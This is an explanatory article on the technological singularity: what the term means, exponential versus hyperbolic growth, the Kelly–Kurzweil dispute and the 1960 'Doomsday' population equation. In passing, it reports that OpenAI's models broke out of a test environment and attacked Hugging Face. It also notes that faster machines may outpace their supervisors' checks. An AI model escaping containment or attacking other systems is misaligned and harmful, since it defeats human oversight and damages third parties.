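# Does the technological singularity have a far side? Growth models, takeoff and the limits of prediction

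## What "singularity" and "far side" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or whoever produces it becomes so intelligent, that human affairs change beyond recognition. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about by helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later gave it its present name.

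People who accept the idea of a technological singularity, and many who do not, speak of life "after the singularity". The phrase suggests that a burst of change will bring the world into a new period. "Far side" refers to that later period, which is taken to be distinct from the present, or settled, or at least possible to describe. Whether the term refers to anything depends on what "singularity" means, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings.

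### History of the word

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though it is often attributed to von Neumann, and it does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on a related worry, that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and other things may come to occupy the human mind.

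I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

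Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He was using the word in a magazine article by 1983, but most later authors cite *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but he thought that without superhuman minds the world would get only "a glut of technical riches,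 never properly absorbed".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the definition again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which described "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil replaced Vinge's point with a period and made speed central to the definition. He also expects greater-than-human intelligence, but he expects people to merge with it, so that the civilization on the other side remains a human one. The looser usage has since spread. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, used the word in a sense much nearer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's when he said "we are now in the singularity" while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

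### Four senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero itself. A literal technological singularity would be a date at which some measure of progress becomes infinite. Some growth equations produce such a date, but hardly anyone expects the world to follow them that far. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among his nine meanings and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, however steep they look. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist and singularity sceptic Ed Felten pointed out that a literal singularity would require machine intelligence to double in less and less time until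 the doubling time reached zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that.

In notes for a lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics for a place where "some regularity property is lost", and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The graph of the absolute value of x, for example, is a V. At its tip the slope jumps from −1 to +1, so the curve is not smooth there, but every value on it is finite. A singularity of this sort has a far side, since the right-hand arm of the V is as smooth as the left. A proof that nothing real can become infinite therefore applies only to the literal sense of the word, in which something does become infinite, though critics sometimes offer it as a refutation of the whole idea.

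The other three senses of "singularity" are steady acceleration, a limit on foresight, and an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) treated them as three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI among them, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart |
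| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the present | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than human ones can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

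The name "event horizon" comes from the surface around a black hole. Light from inside that surface never reaches an outside observer. Both of the lower rows also use the word "intelligence", which Muehlhauser (2012) defines as an agent's capacity to steer the world efficiently towards what the agent prefers, across many kinds of task. By that definition, a machine can be more intelligent than a person without resembling one.

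Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. If technological change speeds up further change, minds better than human ones arrive sooner. Those minds can then accelerate change further, and a world that they shape is likely to be strange. The strong claims conflict when, for example, someone forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law, the rule that computing power doubles about every eighteen months, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers. The strong explosion claim is itself hard to reconcile with the strong event horizon claim, since "superintelligence, and then physical limits" already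 roughly describes what lies ahead.

Sandberg reached the same three main groupings from his longer list. Some of the lesser-known meanings he left outside them matter for the far side because their definitions include an "after". One is a phase transition, in which a new form of organisation takes over, as when artificial minds succeed humanity. Another is a complexity disaster, in which an ever more interconnected world becomes unstable and has to develop by different rules after the crisis. The clearest case is the inflexion point, when technology develops at its fastest, just before it starts to slow down. On this view, progress follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, and the singularity is the steep middle. Readers who picture a burst of change followed by calm have this meaning in mind, often without knowing it. Yudkowsky dismisses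 it because the definition comes with no argument that progress has such a shape and does not spell out what would follow if it did.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Steady acceleration is the mathematically simplest sense of "singularity". It means exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in every unit of time. At 3% a year, a savings account adds 3 to a balance of 100 and 6 to a balance of 200. People experience these growing increases as acceleration.

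The time the quantity takes to double also stays constant. For a yearly growth rate g, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, it is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 50 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 4.4 |
| 10% | about 7 years | 117 |
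| about 60% | 1.5 years | about 10 billion |

The bottom row is Moore's law. According to the CITP post, the law held for roughly fifty years, long enough for 33 doublings. All four rows follow the same rule, and Felten used such figures to show that exponential growth is common in nature and society. He found computers remarkable for their high percentage growth rate.

Kurzweil illustrates the effect with a lake whose owner fears that lily pads will cover the water and kill his fish. For months he sees only small patches, and he goes on holiday with less than 1% of the lake covered. When he returns a few weeks later, the pads cover the whole lake. Their doubling time stayed the same throughout. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so a lake that is 1/128 covered, a little under 0.8%, is only seven doublings from full.

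Kurzweil gets his most quoted numbers by applying the same arithmetic to technology as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. By that estimate, the entire twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first to something like twenty thousand. These figures depend on the assumption that progress is a single quantity that can be measured, as lily pads on a lake can be counted.

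Some quantities grow faster than any exponential because their percentage growth rate rises without limit, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil believes information technology grows this way because, as computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate.

### Three questions about a far side

Talk of a far side combines three questions. Is there a boundary, meaning a date or a short stretch of years that divides before from after? Does a settled state follow, whose main features last for a long time? Can anyone foresee, from this side, what comes next? Answering one does not answer the others, but they are easy to confuse because a person who crosses a border into a country expects it to have a fixed shape and expects a map of it to exist.

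Vinge treats them differently. He believes in a boundary, though in 2005 he allowed that a gradual transition might take years and leave people arguing about when it began and ended. He doubts that anyone can see far beyond it. His 1993 paper gives no reason to expect a settled state after the singularity, since he expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales. The paper does describe a settled future, but only for the case where the singularity fails to happen. If nobody could automate the design of better hardware, he wrote, improvement would level off. People would probably look back on the result as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

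Kurzweil answers all three differently. He says there is no mathematical discontinuity, and the break exists only from the standpoint of people with unenhanced minds. He does expect a kind of ceiling once intelligence uses nearly all the matter and energy in this part of the universe for computing, after which it can grow only by spreading outwards. He calls seeing past the event horizon "difficult, although not impossible".

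A plateau could exist even if we cannot predict what it would be like. Sandberg considers the possibility that nature contains a finite stock of useful facts, which become harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge would then follow a logistic curve and flatten out at a ceiling. Someone might be sure of this and still have no idea what the people or machines at the ceiling would know, let alone what they would want.

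The reverse is also possible. A civilization might spread through space forever without settling into a final state. It still could not travel faster than light, so, as Sandberg notes, the volume it can reach after a time t grows no faster than t cubed. This growth has no ceiling, but in the long run it is slower than any exponential. After three hundred years the reachable volume grows by about 1% a year, and after three thousand years by about 0.1%. We can calculate this limit today without understanding the minds of the travellers, and it applies to every kind of growth that needs space or raw materials.

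Foresight is a matter of degree, and even people who doubt it tend to make some predictions. Writing about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the next sentence he wrote that people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image.

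## The argument that exponential growth has no far side

Several critics of the singularity start from the arithmetic of constant percentage growth and conclude that there can be neither a boundary nor a settled state beyond it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Technology grows exponentially.
2. Every stretch of an exponential curve looks like every other stretch once someone rescales the graph.
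3. So no date separates a "before" from an "after".
4. The growth does not end.
5. So no stable new state follows.

Claim (2), about the shape of the curve, is mathematical. Claims (1) and (4), that technology grows this way and always will, are empirical, so no proof can settle them. The other two claims are inferences, and both are weaker than they look.

### Why every stretch looks alike

Let the size of a quantity at time t be x(t) = Ce^(kt), where C is its size at time zero, e is about 2.718, and k sets the growth rate. Moving along the curve by any length of time s gives

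x(t + s) = Ce^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) · x(t).

The multiplier e^(ks) does not contain t, so a wait of s years multiplies the quantity by the same number whenever the wait begins. Something that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024 over any ten-year period. If the graph of years 10 to 20 is shrunk vertically by that factor, it has exactly the same shape as the graph of years 0 to 10.

The historian Derek de Solla Price wrote in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. Steady exponential growth would make this well-known remark true at other times too, though people easily mistake it for a fact about a unique moment. Price also found, as Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Suppose the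 number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each of them lives for another 45. That number would double three times in 45 years, so seven-eighths of all scientists so far, or about 88%, would still be alive, whether the year was 1763, 1863 or 1963.

### The knee that moves

Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees. On ordinary axes, the point where the curve seems to bend sharply upwards depends on where the graph ends.

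Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a viewer sees the knee of the curve where it reaches a tenth of the graph's height. The knee is then always 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge.

| Last year on the graph | Height of the graph | Apparent knee | Height of the curve at year 20, as a share of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | year 16.7 | 100% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | year 26.7 | 0.1% |
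| 40 | about 1 trillion | year 36.7 | 0.0001% |

Year 20 is at the top of a steep rise on the shortest graph but on the flat part of the other two. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, whom amitp quotes, likewise observed that the knee always seems to lie in the recent past, and that anyone who plots the curve again five years later will find that the knee has moved forward five years. A logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by ten, removes the knee. As the Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains, exponential growth is a straight line on such a graph, while faster-than-exponential growth curves upwards.

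amitp called exponentials "scale-free", and a reader, Keith Duggar, corrected him. Stretching the time axis does change the curve, because k fixes how long a doubling takes. An exponential therefore has a characteristic duration, but it has no characteristic date.

### Kelly, Drum and the "Countdown to Singularity"

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a general objection to the singularity from the fact that an exponential curve has no knee. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever people look back over exponential growth, and wrote that it has always been near and always will be. He reissued the essay in 2026.

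Kurzweil rests part of his case on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in his book, which plots major events in the history of life and technology. Its logarithmic axes show how long ago each event happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The events fall close to a straight line, which stops about thirty years before the book came out. In a blog post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Drum thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but asked why the singularity was still forty years off when the chart put it "right on our doorstep".

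The figure of a week arises because each gap on a line like this one is a roughly fixed fraction of the time that has passed since. In Drum's examples, major inventions came several thousand years apart ten thousand years ago and a few decades apart a century ago. Both gaps are roughly a quarter or a third of the time elapsed, so a month ago the gap would be about a week. The gaps shrink to nothing at whatever date the person drawing the line takes as the present. Kelly concluded that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a graph in 1800, he would have found the singularity happening in 1800.

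Kurzweil rejected the extension, first in an email to Drum and then in a published reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). A logarithmic axis that counts backwards from the present never reaches the present, so it cannot extend into the future. To extend a trend, forecasters must plot it against ordinary calendar dates, keep the logarithmic scale for the other axis, and check that nothing will stop the growth. According to Kurzweil, the chart shows only that change sped up in the past.

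He is right about this, and Kelly made a further mistake in reading the straight line as exponential growth. If major inventions arrive at an exponentially rising rate, so that the gap between them halves every fifty years and is now ten years, then the gap was forty years a century ago. A month ago it was still ten years, not a week. The gaps can shrink to nothing at a particular date only if growth is faster than exponential. Drum's extension therefore shows a danger of using one kind of chart. Kelly's other point, that no place on an exponential curve is special, does not depend on the chart.

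Kurzweil agreed that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said he had never meant infinity, only a horizon that is difficult to see past. He added an example of how people can experience two stretches of the same exponential differently. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, once grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two stretches are identical on a logarithmic graph, but only the second reached a number that is large relative to the world's population.

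Kelly accepted that the world could shift to a new level of organisation, but he thought the people going through the shift would not perceive it. He illustrated this with cavemen round a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking while the rest have no idea what he means. When he reissued the essay, a reader objected that in a phase transition the rules change abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly. Water, for example, cools degree by degree and then freezes at zero. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated such a transition with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now". He thereby conceded that a boundary can exist on a smooth curve, although the curve will not show where it is.

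### Altman's smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He notes that life is still ordinary in many ways, since robots don't walk the streets and people still die of disease. He explains that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". People get used to each advance, he says, so they marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects the 2030s to be wildly different from any decade before, but he thinks people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

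Human perception may help to explain the feeling. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's first CITP post, pointed out that people mostly notice proportional change. A clerk might need a minute to make a ledger entry, an adding machine a couple of seconds, and a punched-card tabulator a hundredth of a second. Each step was a huge gain, but nobody would notice the tabulator's hundred operations a second if they were added to a modern machine that performs billions. Exponential growth multiplies by the same ratio in each equal period, so it seems steady to people who judge by ratios, however much growth has already happened.

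So the smoothness Altman describes is evidence about how change feels, but people could still cross an important threshold along the way. Parts of his essay also don't fit a single exponential. Altman says that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". A jump in the growth rate would bend the line on a logarithmic graph at a particular date. Smooth growth is not necessarily safe, either. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to persuade readers that all will be well when the default is that it will not.

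Gradual change also makes it hard to agree on whether the singularity has come. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that on Altman's view people could treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. He interviewed Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, shortly after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson did not think the singularity had arrived. The models were still pursuing a task people had given them, he said, and OpenAI could still shut them down. He would want to see AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Jackson and Altman could agree on every growth figure and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived, because they use different thresholds.

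### Fixed scales on a smooth curve

Every stretch of an exponential curve looks like every other, so no date on the curve itself separates before from after. This argument relies on rescaling, which treats 80,000 nodes and 80 million as the same picture in different units. But human limits do not rescale with the curve. People live for about eighty years, think at the speed their neurons allow, and have skills within a certain range. An exponential that starts below a fixed level L reaches it exactly once, at t = ln(L/C)/k, and rescaling the graph does not change that date.

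One of amitp's readers proposed a knee of this kind, the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, but admitted that the idea "eludes formalism". Vinge also used humans as the reference point when he wrote that "from the human point of view" the change would throw away all the previous rules.

A human lifetime is the least straightforward of these scales. Under steady exponential growth, every lifetime contains the same number of doublings. At 3% a year, a quantity grows about 10.6-fold over eighty years, whatever the century. A lifetime can therefore mark a particular date only if we count something in absolute terms, such as the major inventions one person lives to see. Nearly everyone died in the technical world of their birth when inventions came thousands of years apart, but once the gaps shrank to a few decades, everyone had to adapt more than once. That change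 was a real boundary, and humanity crossed it long ago without any kink in the growth curve. Tim Tyler makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's definition in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. He argues that technology fast enough to transform human life irreversibly is not much of a prediction, because it has already happened.

A boundary may still lie ahead at the point where machines think faster than people. Vinge observed that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can, because they try out possibilities in their heads. He thought that machines running such trials much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. As long as a machine works more slowly than its supervisors, they can check each step before it takes the next. A machine that steadily gets faster will eventually overtake them, and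 after that they can check only a sample of its steps or the final result.

Human skill matters because machines can help workers for a long time before replacing them, and horses offer a precedent. England's great age of canal building began around 1750. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that a horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as in a cart. Cheaper transport increased traffic so much that the demand for horses held steady or grew, though some observers had expected it to fall sharply. Engines also improved gradually, but once they could pull loads more cheaply than horses, further progress reduced the demand for horses.

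It is less clear whether there is a "human level" for machines to cross. Tyler objects that people differ widely in intelligence and that machines are good at different things from people, so machines will overtake them gradually. The history of computer chess supports him. Players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner, in 1957. No program passed the best human rating on record until 2006, when one was rated 2902. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of about 43 points a year. They also made no great leap near the top. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.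 The most notable jump, worth four years, came in 2008, after programs had already overtaken the best human players.

The boundary in chess is real, because no person can now compete with the best programs, but programs took half a century to cross it. AI may pass through the human range in other skills at other times, which would blur the boundary for intelligence as a whole. That boundary could also be narrower than the one in chess. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* puts the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 Elo points, and very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. If general AI scaled as brains do on that estimate, it would go from beginner to champion in seven doublings, while a chess program would need at least thirty-five from hardware alone.

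Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is a threshold on a smooth curve. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs it as an extrapolation of computing hardware combined with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. Because the growth is exponential, even a large error in that guess moves the date relatively little. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil gives a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second for imitating a human brain. That factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about ten years at the pace of Moore's law. But this helps only if the threshold belongs on the curve at all. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts Moore's law but asks how anyone arrives at the labels that equate points on the curve with the brains of various animals. If raw computing speed is not what makes a brain intelligent, those labels are wrong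 wherever they are placed.

### The claims of fact

None of this affects the self-similarity of exponentials, which is a theorem. It means that nobody can find a boundary by studying the shape of the curve, though one could still exist. The argument also depends on technology growing exponentially.

Whether growth looks exponential depends on what people measure. In a second Princeton CITP post, Felten notes that computer power and algorithm performance both rose exponentially for more than thirty years, while the resulting chess ratings rose in an almost straight line. He sees the same diminishing returns in health, where the benefits of more computing have grown more like a savings account than like Moore's law. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the opposite objection in a comment on the first CITP post, arguing that over the long run almost every measure of human output has grown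 faster than exponentially. If so, stretches of history do not all look alike, because their percentage growth rates differ.

Endless growth faces physical limits in the very long run, and may run into trouble much sooner. Price emphasized the logistic character of scientific growth more than its exponential rise, and expected science to saturate. He warned that the world would soon run short of resources and talent for research. *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024) describes an expansion that continued despite the limits he had predicted. Price may have been right that growth must level off but wrong about when. Kenny remarked that many processes that look exponential are really logistic, and that their turning point is almost impossible to predict until it is very close.

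Growth without end would rule out a final size, but not every kind of stable state. The growth rate could stay the same, and so could a society's laws or its rulers. A savings account that pays 3% for ever, for example, never reaches a final balance, but its terms can stay the same.

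## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

Exponential growth stays finite at every date, but growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity at a particular moment, called a finite-time singularity. The equation for such growth has no valid solution beyond that moment. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, which put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

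### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be any quantity that helps to produce more of itself, such as population, knowledge or economic output. A simple equation for its growth is

dA/dt = kA^r.

The left side is the speed at which A grows. On the right, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly the current size of A affects that speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r − 1). As A gets bigger, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises without limit if r is above 1. The table uses k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1.

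| r | Solution | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

For r above 1, dividing the equation by A^r and integrating from a starting value A0 gives

A^(1 − r) = A0^(1 − r) − k(r − 1)t.

Because 1 − r is negative, the left side shrinks towards zero as A grows. The right side falls in a straight line and hits zero at

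t* = A0^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1)),

and at that moment A is infinite. With r = 2, k = 1 and A0 = 1, the formula gives t* = 1. A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a single unit of time. A curve of this shape, C/(t* − t), is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic growth.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a family of curves that shows how the date depends on r:

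x = (n/(n − t))^n.

Each curve starts at 1 and solves the growth equation with k = 1 and r = 1 + 1/n. It becomes infinite at t = n. As n increases, r gets closer to 1 and the date comes later. In the limit, the curve becomes the exponential e^t, which has no such date.

| n | r | Date of infinity | Size at t = 0.5 | Size at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | no value |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.78 | no value |
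| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.67 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 1.65 | 169 |
| no limit | 1 | never | 1.65 | 148 |

At t = 0.5, the bottom three curves differ by little more than 1%, so someone with rough measurements from that period could not tell whether growth would reach infinity at t = 10, at t = 100 or never.

### The "Doomsday" paper of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. If the growth rate falls steadily as numbers rise, the result is a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 1960) argued that people are different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another for food and space, but people form coalitions, until the whole species is playing a two-person game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so in the paper's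 model the growth rate rises with the size of the population.

They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/n), where N is the number of people (the paper uses k for the letter n). This is the growth equation with r = 1 + 1/n, and its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^n.

To find the three constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and chose the values that best fit the curve to them. The results were t* = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 179 billion, and n = 0.990. That makes r about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola of the worked example. It differed from the estimates by about 7% on average.

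The point 0.87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November, and von Foerster was born on 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the choice of day was a joke, and pointed to the error of five and a half years either way that the paper prints beside the date. The *Newsweek* article, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), was published on that day.

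On this curve, each doubling uses up about half the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.50.) *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The curve reaches 179 billion people one year before the date and passes 60 trillion one day before, which leaves each person about two square metres of the Earth's land. Von Foerster and his colleagues trusted technology to keep feeding everyone, as they thought it had for a hundred generations, and concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

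### What the population did

The authors' constants give the figures in the second column below. The third column holds United Nations estimates, rounded.

| Year | Curve | Actual population | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | more than three times too high |

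The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s they were more accurate than those of many demographers. If anything, the population was ahead of the projections. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* piece, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date.

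Those successes hid a slowdown in population growth. The curve requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, and has since fallen to about 1%. Because the population was ahead of the curve in the mid-1970s, its size did not fall behind for about another twenty years. During that time, a forecaster who compared only the totals would have kept trusting the equation.

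Population growth had sped up because medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. As more children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities, according to *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. Falling death rates could not have sustained the acceleration in any case, because once nearly every child survives, few early deaths are left to prevent and further growth depends on births.

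Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, and a pregnancy lasts nine months. Even if all of them had a baby every year, the population could grow by only about 25% a year. The equation eventually requires the population to double in six months, so it was bound to fail before its date, whatever happened to food or land.

According to Origo, the latest United Nations projection is that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. Many governments now worry about low birth rates and shrinking workforces.

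Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper's last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one method. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports. They had expected such a cut to be extraordinarily difficult, but it happened mostly without the taxes.

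Commentators still disagree about how seriously they meant the forecast. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argued in *Science* shortly before the anniversary that the mathematics was sound but that the paper mistook a passing demographic pattern for a timeless law. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the tongue-in-cheek tone. In Rocha's view, von Foerster and his coauthors expected social, biological or ecological limits to act before the date. The paper's closing pages support Rocha on this, but they also contain the claim that the principle behind the curve "will hold for at least three more" generations.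 Birchenall's criticism applies to that claim even if the doomsday was a joke.

### How firmly the data fixed the date

The 1960 paper tests its reliability by estimating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday with its equation and the population figures of their time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts the accuracy of its own prediction at about ten years.

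These errors shrink, but so does the time left before the supposed date. Charlemagne lived about 1,230 years before it, and his error would have been about a quarter of that time, as Elizabeth's would have been of the time left in her day. For Napoleon and von Foerster, the share is around 15%. Someone who is always wrong by a fixed share of the remaining time will seem to get closer to the right date as it approaches, even if nothing is going to happen then.

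The fit also allows other dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, invites readers to move doomsday to about 2100 and set the exponent n to 1.17, which still fits the data reasonably well. This is Moravec's family applied to real data. Raising n from 0.99 to 1.17 lowers r only from 2.01 to 1.85, but it moves the date by more than seventy years. The paper's error of 5.5 years therefore describes the uncertainty only for someone who already accepts the model and the fitting method.

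Later data moved the date as well. If a population follows a hyperbola with n = 1, then one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. A line through the actual figures for 1960 and 2000 reaches zero in about 2038. Because growth slowed over the next twenty years, a line through the figures for 2000 and 2020 reaches zero more than fifty years later, in about 2092.

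Researchers disagree about how much of history the hyperbola describes. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press that it matches the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the population grew exponentially, then somewhat faster, and entered a hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Extending that phase gives a singularity in 2030. On this account, the hyperbolic phase lasted under three centuries, much less than the "two millennia" in the 1960 paper.

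### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, gives the best-known mechanism for accelerating growth, which a good fit alone does not explain. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. A society with twice as many people should therefore improve its technology about twice as fast. For most of history, better technology then supported more people instead of making each person richer.

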